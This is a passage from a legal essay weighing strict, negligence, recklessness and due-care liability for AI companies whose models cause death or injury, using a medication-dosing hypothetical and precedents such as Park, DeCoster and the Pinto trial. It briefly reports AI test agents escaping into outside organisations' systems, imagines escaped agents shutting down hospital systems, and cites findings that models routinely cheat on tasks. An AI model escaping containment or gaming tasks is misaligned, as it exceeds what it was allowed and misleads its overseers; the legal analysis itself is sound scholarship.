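Strict liability could also remove differences in how the law treats companies that are not equally at fault. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left the test environments connected to the internet, according to Cohen and colleagues. A company that knowingly reduces safeguards is easier to call reckless than one that mistakenly believes its test is isolated. If a patient had died in each case, the two companies would be treated alike under the sample offence.

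Causation could still defeat the charge. After a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, an ambulance had to take a seriously ill woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors dropped the homicide inquiry because they could not show that the delay had killed her. A company could also dispute whether the injury was a "probable consequence" of its conduct. But OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot", and a company that ran the same kind of test afterwards would struggle to argue that no one could foresee an escape, though it could still argue that no one could foresee harm to a hospital.

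### Officers who did not know

A company's conviction does not by itself make its officers guilty. But under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the government can convict an officer who had the power to prevent a violation, even if he neither took part in it nor knew about it. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich was the president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, relabeled them and shipped them to doctors. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted him, and the Supreme Court upheld the conviction 5–4. Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had put the burden on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were otherwise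 innocent. He did not define who stood in such a relation and left much to the good sense of prosecutors, judges and juries.

*United States v. Park* (1975) gave a clearer test. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found signs of rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Park asked the company's lawyer, who told him that the local vice president was dealing with the problem, but inspectors still found evidence of rodents at their next visit. The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction because his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation, and he had failed to do so. His fine was $50 on each of five counts.

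An officer can raise the defence that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Under *Park*, he must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he had the power to prevent it. Courts have read the defence narrowly. In *United States v. Y. Hata & Co.* (1976), the Ninth Circuit rejected it for a food company that had not kept birds out of its warehouse, because the company had ordered materials for a wire cage too late.

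An AI executive's defence that nobody can prevent every mistake a model makes would probably fail if "prevent" includes declining to sell the product, since the head of a medication software company can always do that. The defence would work better for an officer whose colleagues launched the tool without her required approval, or for one in charge of a different product.

The doctrine also requires a prosecutor to find an officer who had authority over the particular danger. Since the intrusion, OpenAI has been writing clearer rules about who can stop a test run. These rules are sensible, and they would also help a prosecutor identify the responsible officer if Congress applied the doctrine to AI testing.

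Congress would not need to pass a new law to cover some medical AI. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act prohibits selling adulterated or misbranded medical devices, including devices without a required clearance. If the medication tool is a device that requires clearance and the deployer sells it without one, the responsible officer could be guilty of a misdemeanour even if she believed it was exempt. The offence would be the sale, whether or not a patient died.

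Under section 2.07(6)(a) of the MPC, a person is responsible for conduct he performs or causes in the company's name as if he had acted for himself. An engineer who switches on the medication tool could therefore be personally guilty under a strict version of the sample offence. Under section 2.07(6)(b), a manager who fails to perform a duty that the law imposes on the company is liable only if he had primary responsibility for that duty and his omission was reckless. So the junior engineer who acted may be easier to convict than the executive who did nothing, which is almost the reverse of *Park*'s purpose. The drafter of an AI offence should specify which individuals it covers, or limit it to companies.

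### Jail after a salmonella outbreak

In 2010 eggs from Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak. Federal health officials estimated that about 56,000 people may have fallen ill. Austin DeCoster owned the company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Both pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers. The government agreed it had no evidence that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

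In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. Judge Murphy reasoned that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent or correct the violations, not for what their employees had done. She considered three months a relatively small penalty for an offence with a one-year maximum. Judge Gruender agreed with the result but read *Park* as requiring negligence. He thought the record showed it, because the company had repeatedly found salmonella in its barns and had not done enough about it. Judge Beam dissented because he thought the Constitution did not allow prison without proof of a guilty mind.

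*DeCoster* contradicts the claim that strict liability is only for trivial harms. Contaminated food can kill, and this outbreak made thousands of people ill. The penalty, however, was small compared with the five years available for a third-degree felony. The case therefore supports a limit based on the sanction, but not the MPC's limit. Under section 2.05(2), a conviction based on absolute liability would have been for a violation, and the judge could not have imposed any prison time.

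*DeCoster* is a weaker precedent for imprisoning a careful AI executive than it first appears. The DeCosters had warning signs, and one of the two judges who upheld their sentences relied on their negligence. But a prosecutor could cite another part of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which makes a second violation after a conviction a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, even without an intent to defraud. Congress has thus sometimes authorized more than a token sentence for a strict liability offence.

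### Dividing the dosing case between developer and deployer

The sample offence applies to "a developer or deployer" and provides no way to choose between them. Both companies can be but-for causes of the same death, so both could be guilty.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility for harm by AI agents can be divided among several companies. A civil court can split the damages, making one company pay 70 per cent and another 30. A criminal court can impose different fines, but it must find each company either guilty or not guilty of the felony. The legislature therefore has to decide which company the offence should apply to.

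Control, knowledge and the ability to prevent the injury are sensible grounds for that decision. The deployer controls how the model is used, since it chose to apply it to medicine, wrote the tool's instructions and decided whether a pharmacist must approve each dose. It also knows that a patient will receive the dose shown on the screen. The developer controls the model itself, and can change it or cut off access if it hosts it. It may also know how often the model confuses units across thousands of tasks. A small change to the facts can change which company was better placed to prevent the death.

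| Facts | Company better placed to prevent the death |
|---|---|
| The deployer never tested a dose | Deployer |
| The developer forbade medical use in its terms, and the deployer ignored this | Deployer |
| The developer's tests showed that the model confused units, and it did not tell customers | Developer |
| The developer changed the hosted model without notice, and the errors began | Developer, unless the deployer could have kept the old version |
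| Both tested carefully, and an unforeseen phrasing produced the error | Neither clearly |

A court that read the sample offence literally could convict both companies in every row. The rule that a death must be a probable consequence might protect the developer in the second row, but a court might think it foreseeable that some customers ignore terms of use.

A drafter could limit the offence to companies that could have stopped the use that caused the injury. In the dosing case, that would normally include the deployer, which can switch off its tool. It would also include a developer that hosts the model, which might seem harsh if the developer did not know the tool existed. The drafter could require that the developer knew of the medical use, but prosecutors would then have to prove a mental state again. Civil law can instead direct all claims against one company and let it recover from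 the others by contract, but a company cannot pass on a criminal conviction.

### When the developer publishes the weights

The division changes if the developer openly releases the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone can run the model. Suppose the deployer downloads them, retrains the model on hospital records and runs it on its own computers. The developer may never learn that the tool exists, and it cannot correct the downloaded copy, monitor the doses or cut off access.

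After release, the deployer has nearly all the control and can keep the same version for as long as it likes and test it thoroughly. But the developer had complete control before release, and it knew that it could never recall the weights. If its own tests had shown that the model often confused units, publishing the weights without a warning would be a good reason to hold it responsible as well. If the problem appeared only after the deployer retrained the model, the case against the developer would be much weaker.

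A deployer that retrains a model may also change it so much that the deployer becomes the developer of a new one. One possible boundary comes from the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That test is reasonably easy to apply, but it would suit a criminal statute badly because a small amount of retraining can introduce a fatal error.

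A rule based only on the power to stop the injury would never cover an open-weight developer after release. It would also give developers a reason to publish a dangerous model instead of hosting it, because losing control of the model would also end their criminal exposure. A legislature could close that gap with a separate duty to test the model before release, but a developer could comply with that duty and still be unable to prevent a death years later.

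Some open models may come from loose groups of volunteers. Under section 2.07(3), an unincorporated association can be convicted for an act only if a statute outside the code expressly provides for it, and the presumption in section 2.07(2) covers only corporations. A statute that refers only to a "developer" is probably not express enough. Unless the statute names associations, prosecutors would have to charge the individual volunteers, who could go to prison for an offence that lawmakers probably wrote with large companies in mind.

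## Offences that keep some element of fault

The MPC already makes it a serious crime to cause a death if the prosecution can prove fault about the death. Negligent homicide carries the same maximum prison term as the sample offence, and manslaughter carries twice that. A legislature that wants AI companies to answer for deaths could rely on these crimes. It could also adopt a rule between these crimes and strict liability, under which a company is guilty unless it proves that it was careful.

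### Killing, endangering and catastrophe

| Crime | Fault | What must happen | Grade and maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter (section 210.3) | Recklessness | A death | Second-degree felony, ten years |
| Negligent homicide (section 210.4) | Negligence | A death | Third-degree felony, five years |
| Reckless endangerment (section 211.2) | Recklessness | Conduct that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury | Misdemeanour, one year |
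| Causing catastrophe (section 220.2(1)) | Purpose or knowledge | A catastrophe | Second-degree felony, ten years |
| Causing catastrophe (section 220.2(1)) | Recklessness | A catastrophe | Third-degree felony, five years |
| Risking catastrophe (section 220.2(2)) | Recklessness | A risk of catastrophe | Misdemeanour, one year |

In the dosing case, the product lead who read the test results and shipped the tool without a check on units could be guilty of manslaughter. The deployer whose staff never tested a dose could be guilty of negligent homicide, while the careful deployer is guilty of neither crime. Both crimes are defined in the criminal code, so a court could convict the company itself only if a high managerial agent was involved.

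Reckless endangerment doesn't require an injury, so the product lead commits it on the day she switches the tool on, even if pharmacists catch every wrong dose. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that any patient would otherwise have lived, which helps if nobody kept a log of the fatal output. But the crime is only a misdemeanour, so if a patient had died, a prosecutor would use it as a fallback.

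Unlike the MPC, the sample offence treats death and serious injury alike. Suppose the patient survives with permanent brain damage. Under section 211.1, recklessly causing that injury is ordinarily simple assault, a misdemeanour. It becomes a second-degree felony only if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life. Negligently causing the injury is assault only if the defendant used a "deadly weapon". The American Law Institute defined that term to include a device that, as used, "is known to be capable of producing death". A prosecutor could argue that a medication tool fits this definition, but a court would probably reject the argument. If it did, the deployer that never tested a dose would have committed no assault, although even the careful deployer would be guilty of a felony under the sample offence.

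Section 220.2(1) covers catastrophes caused by explosions, floods, poison gas and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". That might include a faulty update that sends tenfold doses to four hundred hospitals in one night, but not a single overdose. Recklessly causing a catastrophe is, oddly, a lesser felony than recklessly killing one person, so prosecutors would charge manslaughter if they could prove a particular death. It is unclear whether the misdemeanour of risking a catastrophe applies to software, because that crime covers only fire, explosives and the other "dangerous means listed" for the felony.

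Section 220.2(3) may be more useful than either. It punishes a person who knowingly or recklessly fails to take reasonable measures to prevent or mitigate a catastrophe, if he did or assented to the act that threatens it. A company that learned of the faulty update at midnight and left it running until morning could be guilty for that failure alone. A prosecutor relying on an omission must ordinarily find a separate legal duty to act, but this section supplies the duty. The section would also fit the case of a developer whose agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face intrusion, and began shutting down hospital systems.

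### Why a jury acquitted Ford

The Pinto prosecution shows that a company whose own engineers knew of a danger can still be far from a reckless homicide conviction. On 10 August 1978, a van hit a 1973 Pinto from behind on a highway in Elkhart County, Indiana. The resulting fire killed Judy Ulrich, her sister Lynn and their cousin Donna. *The Pinto Legacy* (Becker, Jipson and Bruce) reports that the van's driver had been reaching for a dropped cigarette. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide.

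The largest possible fine was $30,000. Ford reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence, while the prosecutor's trial budget was $20,000, according to *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), which reprints press reports from the time. Ford had more at stake than the fine because a conviction would have helped other Pinto owners sue and, as *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains, raised the prospect that executives could face charges over financial decisions that led to deaths.

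Harley Copp, a former senior Ford engineer, testified that the Pinto's body could protect its occupants in a rear impact at 40 to 50 miles per hour, but that Ford, to save money, had designed the fuel tank to withstand only 20. Ford's witness Douglas Toms, a former head of the federal road safety agency, described the 1973 Pinto as "very conventional" for a small car of its year.

Much of the trial concerned causation. Prosecutors put the difference in speed between the vehicles at 15 to 35 miles per hour, while Ford put it above 55. A Ford witness said that no subcompact of the period could have survived a collision at 50 miles per hour without leaking fuel. A hospital orderly testified that Judy Ulrich had told him, shortly before she died, that she had stopped on the road to retrieve her fuel cap. If the Pinto was standing still, Ford's figure was more plausible, and a better tank might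 not have saved anyone.

The judge also refused to admit documents that the prosecutor considered crucial, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. These probably included Ford's crash tests on earlier Pintos, which he excluded because the 1973 design was different. The jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal and acquitted Ford unanimously after 26 hours of deliberation. Becker and colleagues report that some jurors said afterwards that they did not think the Pinto was safe but found the evidence insufficient.

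In his 1980 article *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, Epstein argues that Indiana should never have prosecuted Ford. Civil courts had told manufacturers to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the harm it would prevent. Prosecutors said Ford had refused to fit a $10 part to 20 million vehicles, which would have prevented an estimated 180 deaths and as many injuries. Epstein replies that Ford's refusal was right under civil law if those deaths and injuries were worth less than the $200 million total cost of the parts, or about $1.1 million per death before counting the injuries. He thinks it would be absurd to require this calculation in a civil case and treat it as proof of recklessness in a criminal one. In his view, prosecutors had to prove that Ford's own staff believed the car was unreasonably dangerous.

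He is right that knowing some customers will die is not reckless in itself, since every car maker knows that. But he goes too far in excusing any calculation that rests on an honest mistake. Under the MPC, the jury, not the defendant, decides whether taking a known risk was a gross deviation from lawful conduct, so an executive who sincerely valued a life at $500 would still be reckless.

Epstein also objects that the theory had no natural limit. Ford had exposed every Pinto buyer to the same danger, so on the prosecution's reasoning each sale was a crime and the deaths were only "a dramatic detail". But the MPC's crime of reckless endangerment rests on the same reasoning.

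Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002) interviewed 22 participants and observers for *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* and concluded that the case had helped shape corporate liability despite Ford's acquittal.

Prosecutors do better when the warnings are specific and one person received them. Just Security contrasts Ford's acquittal with *People v. Knoller*, in which Knoller's two dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their California apartment building. People had told her to muzzle and train the dogs, which had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, about thirty times. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge, but California's highest court held that awareness of endangering another person's life is enough for implied malice. A product lead who received thirty complaints of wrong doses would be in a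 position closer to Knoller's than to Ford's.

### The safety driver in Tempe

An Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, reports that the car detected her but neither stopped nor alerted its backup driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Fortune (2019) reports that the automated braking system was off to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", which left Vasquez to intervene.

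These facts look promising for a prosecutor, because somebody chose to rely on a human who had little to do for hours at a time, and people in that position predictably stop paying attention. But Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the case because the local office had previously worked with Uber, cleared the company in a one-page letter without giving reasons. Polk recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

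Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Federal accident investigators had named her failure to monitor the road as the main cause of the crash, according to Motor Authority. They also criticized how Uber assessed safety risks and supervised its drivers, but neither criticism led to a charge.

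Uber's main precaution was a human supervisor, and she became the defendant. The same could happen in the dosing case. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of doses in a shift and misses one error is easy to identify, and a jury can understand his mistake without hearing from engineers. The company could cite his approval as proof that it took the risk seriously. A legislature that relies on negligent homicide should expect some prosecutions to reach only the pharmacist.

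### What a company's own risk report would prove

Large AI developers now publish reports on the dangers they found in testing, which Ford did not do with its crash tests. Slabe mentions a risk report by METR, which found that leading models routinely try to cheat on tasks. He also notes that the companies' own safety frameworks describe their systems as approaching the threshold of helping with biological and chemical weapons.

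Suppose the developer in the dosing case publishes a report that its model gave a dangerous dose in answer to 12 of 40,000 test questions. Courts ordinarily admit a company's own statements as evidence against it. If senior executives approved the report, the report would also help prove that a high managerial agent knew of the risk. A general warning that the model "can make mistakes" would be much weaker evidence because it identifies no particular danger.

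The report could also affect the deployer. If the deployer's engineers read it, they were aware of the risk. If they did not, a prosecutor could argue that they should have, which supports negligence. A company cannot safely avoid this problem by not testing, because failing to test a medical tool is itself evidence of negligence.

The Pinto ruling suggests how a developer might keep such a report out of a trial. If the report describes an earlier version of the model, the developer could argue that the version in the hospital behaves differently. Developers release new versions every few months, so there may be no report on the exact version that produced the fatal dose.

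Besides awareness, recklessness requires that the risk was unjustifiable. At the reported rate, 200,000 doses a year would include about 60 dangerous ones. If pharmacists caught nine in ten, six would reach patients. Whether that is too many depends on how many dangerous doses nurses would have let through without the tool. If they would have let through twenty, the tool prevents fourteen a year, and launching it looks justified. If they would have let through only one, launching it looks reckless. A report that lists only the model's errors can help prove awareness, but it can't establish whether the risk was justifiable.

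A company's own safety threshold could settle some cases. If a developer promised not to release a model for medical use above a certain error rate, then released it above that rate to meet a launch date, the jury could judge the developer by that standard. A developer that stayed below its threshold would argue, as Ford did, that it complied with the standards of the time, but this argument would carry less weight if the company had written the standard itself.

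Good measurement could also expose a developer to a murder charge. If its own figures show that a death somewhere is practically certain, it would cause that death knowingly under the MPC's definition, and a knowing killing is murder. Unlike the definition of recklessness, this one applies even if the risk was justified. Read literally, it would make murderers of people who build bridges knowing that a death is practically certain. A court would surely avoid this result, perhaps by requiring certainty about a particular victim or by applying the Code's general defence for choosing the lesser evil. But a prosecutor could still quote the developer's own calculation to the jury, and its lawyers would have to explain it.

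### Due care as a defence in Canada

Canada's Supreme Court developed a compromise between fault and absolute liability in *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978). The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company's site polluted a creek and a river. Ontario charged the city with discharging the pollution or permitting its discharge. Justice Dickson thought it too hard for prosecutors to prove what had gone on inside a large organisation, but wrong to convict people who had done everything they reasonably could.

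He therefore recognized the middle category that Canadian courts call strict liability. Once the prosecution proves the prohibited act, the defendant can avoid conviction by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it took due care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent. A company shows due care by setting up a proper system to prevent the offence and taking reasonable steps to make the system work. Canadian courts put regulatory offences in this category unless the legislature clearly chose another.

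In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a rule requiring people accused of false advertising to prove due care, although the offence carried a maximum of five years in prison. Canada's constitutional ban on combining absolute liability with prison therefore does not prevent a legislature from placing the burden of proving due care on the accused.

Canada requires more for crimes in its Criminal Code. CIPPIC, a Canadian public interest law clinic, explains that an organisation is guilty of a crime of negligence only if the responsible senior officers departed markedly from the standard of care. The easier route to conviction is mainly for regulatory offences, whereas the sample offence is a felony.

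### Failure to prevent fraud in the United Kingdom

Section 199 of the UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 applies the same structure to a serious crime. A large organisation is guilty if an employee, agent or other "associated" person commits fraud intending to benefit it. The organisation can escape conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. An organisation is "large" if it meets two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. The penalty is an unlimited fine.

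WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) warns that a company's own use of AI could increase its exposure to this offence. But the statute requires that a person committed fraud. If a sales chatbot invents investment returns and no employee knows, no one has acted dishonestly, so there is no fraud that the company failed to prevent.

Another British reform, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, took effect on 29 June and makes a company guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits within his actual or apparent authority, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Freshfields notes that good procedures are no defence. Prosecutors must prove the manager's guilt, including any fault the crime requires, so the company is not strictly liable for the harm. The House of Lords also voted in March to make it an offence to develop or supply a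 chatbot that produces certain content, though developers faced no immediate risk, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026).

### Slabe's offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, published a version of section 199 for AI in August 2026. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the defendant "developed and deployed" the system. It would not have to prove that the system, or anyone at the company, knew or intended anything. The company would avoid conviction by proving that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing, materially assisting or encouraging such harm.

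He places the burden on the company because it has the evidence. A trial would become "a trial of the safeguards, with evidence, in public". In the dosing case, the deployer that never tested would have nothing to produce, while the careful deployer would produce its thousands of test prescriptions and its rule that a pharmacist approve every dose.

Slabe accepts strict liability for civil claims and for regulatory breaches, such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit, but rejects it for serious crimes. He argues that convicting a company that was ready to prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is supposed to express. Strict criminal liability would also discourage useful work. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, he argues, so society loses little if some companies give it up, but nobody can list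 all the beneficial uses of AI. He adds that a strict criminal offence would be politically messy to pass.

His argument about condemnation is his strongest, and it resembles the MPC drafters' reason for confining strict liability to violations. His nuclear comparison is weaker, because a legislature could limit a strict-liability offence to a few dangerous uses, such as setting drug doses.

Slabe's offence sets a stricter standard than MPC negligence, although he calls it, in substance, a negligence offence with the burden reversed. Negligence under the MPC requires a gross deviation from reasonable care, but Slabe would require the company to prove that it took "all reasonable care". A deployer that tested its tool fairly well but skipped one check that most competitors performed would probably be acquitted of negligent homicide and convicted of Slabe's offence.

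The American precedents Slabe cites are also less strict. Under *Park*, for example, if an officer claims he was powerless to prevent the violation, the government must disprove it. Slabe also mentions TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 over its anti-money-laundering programme, but that crime requires a "willful" failure.

The words "developed and deployed" are also a problem. A developer that sells its model has done both, since public release counts as deployment, but the company that built the medication tool may only have deployed one. Read literally, the offence would apply to the developer, which may never have heard of the tool, but not to the company that chose to use the model in medicine. Changing "and" to "or" would cover both companies, and each could then defend its own precautions.

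### When missing safety information leads to a death

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a narrower approach. Companies responsible for self-driving vehicles commit an offence if they give regulators false or misleading safety information, or withhold safety information the law requires. The offence is more serious if the information concerned a particular danger and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, recommended a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the wrongdoing.

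The company's basic wrong is failing to tell the regulator something the regulator was entitled to know, and the injury raises the penalty. This is close to the version of the sample offence that requires a company to break a safety duty first. It also avoids one of the difficulties of the Pinto trial, because jurors would have to decide only whether the company reported its tests accurately, not how safe a fuel tank ought to be.

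A similar law for general-purpose models would cover a developer that knew its model confused milligrams with micrograms and left this out of a required report, but not one that reported every danger honestly and released the model anyway.

The Act also changes who is responsible for the driving. A person in the driver's seat of an authorized self-driving car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. Vasquez would not have been immune, because she was testing a prototype, but the rule makes it harder to blame the person in the driver's seat once a company has declared that its car needs no supervision.

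### Whether a state may make the company prove its care

The American version of the middle course could read:

> "A developer or deployer whose general-purpose AI model causes death or serious bodily injury commits a felony of the third degree. It is a defense for the defendant to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that it took all reasonable care to prevent injuries of that kind."

Due process requires the prosecution to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so the company would argue that the state cannot make it prove that it was careful. It would cite *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), in which Stillman Wilbur had beaten a man to death and said he acted in a frenzy after a sexual advance. Maine's law presumed the "malice" required for murder unless the defendant proved that he acted in the heat of passion on sudden provocation. The Supreme Court held that the prosecution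 must disprove provocation once the evidence properly raises it.

Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the court allowed almost the same thing. Gordon Patterson had shot a man he found with his estranged wife. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, and let a defendant reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving that he had acted under extreme emotional disturbance. The court upheld the law because proving the disturbance did not disprove any element of murder as the state defined it.

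After *Patterson*, the statute's wording matters a great deal. If it punishes a company that "negligently" causes a death and presumes negligence until the company disproves it, negligence is an element and *Mullaney* forbids the presumption. The version quoted above leaves negligence out of the definition of the offence and makes due care a separate defence, which *Patterson* supports even though the trial might be identical.

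Justice Powell, dissenting in *Patterson*, warned that a state could define murder as any physical contact that leads to a death and leave the defendant to prove that he was not at fault. The majority replied that the Constitution limits how states can redefine crimes, but it did not say what those limits were. The due-care version of the sample offence is uncomfortably close to Powell's example.

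The state's best reply is that it could have omitted the defence altogether. If the Constitution allows a strict liability felony, a company has little ground to object to one that includes a defence. This reply works only if the offence would be constitutional without the defence. It probably would be if it applied only to companies, but that is much less certain for an engineer facing five years in prison. If the Sixth Circuit was right in *Wulff* that due process requires fault for such a penalty, the state probably cannot make her prove that she was not at fault.

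If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, a company could also cite *Speiser v. Randall* (1958) to challenge a rule that makes it prove due care after an answer leads to a death. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required people claiming a tax exemption to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court reasoned that people who must prove that their speech is lawful will avoid saying lawful things.

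The MPC permits reversed burdens of proof but discourages them. Under section 1.12, a defendant who raises an affirmative defence ordinarily needs only some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond a reasonable doubt. A statute that requires the defendant to prove a defence must do so "plainly". The drafters included a few such provisions. For example, a person charged with a sexual offence that depends on an age limit above ten has a defence if he proves that he reasonably believed the child was over that limit.

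A statute that allows a due-care defence also needs to override the MPC's downgrade. The prosecution does not have to prove fault, and a company that was only slightly careless is guilty even though it was not negligent under the Code. A court could therefore call the liability absolute and treat the offence as a violation.

### Four versions of the sample offence

Under every version, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant developed or deployed the model and that the model caused the death or serious injury. The versions differ most for companies that were somewhat careless or that kept poor records. If the defendant must prove due care, a deployer that tested its tool properly but lost the results may be unable to do so, while under the negligence version the missing results would help it. The table assumes that the legislature keeps the felony grade and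 that the court accepts the wording as constitutional.

| Version | What the prosecution must prove about fault | What the company must prove to avoid conviction | Careful deployer with good records | Deployer that skipped one ordinary check | Deployer that never tested a dose and saw no risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Nothing | No defence of care | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Due care | Nothing | That it took all reasonable care, on the balance of probabilities | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty |
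| Negligence | A gross failure to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Nothing | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of such a risk, as a gross deviation from lawful conduct | Nothing | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty |

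## Civil strict liability for the same injuries

The Model Penal Code's limit on liability without fault does not apply to civil liability. Section 2.05 covers offences, and a company can owe damages without committing one. Even in a state that enacted the whole Code, the legislature could make the careful deployer in the dosing case pay the patient's family millions of dollars without proof of fault, and it would not have to override any part of the Code. It could do the same for a disaster that killed thousands.

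Civil penalties, which an attorney general or agency seeks on the state's behalf, are also outside the limit. They resemble the fines for violations, but a violation is an offence, so the prosecution must prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. In a suit for a civil penalty, the state usually has to prove only that its case is more likely true than not, so a $5 million penalty can be easier to obtain than a $500 fine for a violation.

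A legislature could build on either of two existing forms of civil strict liability. Product liability usually requires a defect. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities does not, but courts apply it to very few activities.

### Defective products

A business that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. The American Law Institute's Restatement of product liability law describes three kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, however careful the maker was. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective. Some states instead consider a design defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

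Much of this law is less strict than its name suggests because, as Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), weighing a design's risks against its benefits is quite close to asking whether the maker was negligent. The patient's family could rarely rely on a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model would misread the same phrasing. They would have to propose a better design, such as a fixed upper limit on the dose the tool can display. If the careful deployer already had every feasible safeguard, it would probably win under the alternative-design test but might still lose under the consumer test, since no nurse expects a medication tool to multiply a dose by ten.

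Courts have not settled whether software is a product. The trial judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* held that a chatbot was one, and some courts have recently ruled the same way on apps and social media. But product liability also requires a sale or other distribution. If somebody steals a model from its developer, or the developer's internal test goes wrong, the victims ordinarily have to rely on other law. The Hugging Face intrusion came from an internal test, so product liability would probably not have covered it even if someone had died.

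### Abnormally dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the damage the flying debris does, even if the blasting was as careful as possible. Under the newer Restatement test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. An older test, which many courts still follow, weighs six factors: how likely harm is, how serious it would be, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers.

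The requirement of physical harm could exclude many AI incidents. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) proposes applying the doctrine to intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, but acknowledges that courts have traditionally looked for a risk of injury or property damage, not of financial loss or data theft.

The doctrine also covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. If a lorry carrying dynamite runs over a pedestrian, her family must prove negligence, because the risk of explosion is what makes carrying dynamite abnormally dangerous. If a court decided that developing the most advanced models was abnormally dangerous because they could help someone make a biological weapon, an injury from a wrong opioid dose would probably fall outside strict liability for the same reason.

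### Weil's case for strict liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for several years that courts should put frontier AI development in this category. His original proposal, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the problem that nobody could collect compensation after the worst AI catastrophes.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil's main complaint about negligence law is that courts ask too few questions. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a car or whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Weil expects courts to treat AI companies the same way, asking whether a developer performed the standard tests and not whether it should have built the model. But nobody yet knows how to make powerful models reliably safe, so a developer can follow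 every established practice and still release something dangerous.

The victim must also identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil calls this "extremely difficult" in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his paper, and says that declining to build or deploy the model does not count as such a precaution under current law. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only that the model caused the injury.

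Weil accepts that treating a software project like blasting would substantially extend the doctrine. He thinks frontier training easily meets the requirement of uncommon use because it takes enormous computing power. He thinks the harder question is whether the remaining risk is large enough. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) also favours strict liability, relying on developers' admissions that they do not know what their technology can do.

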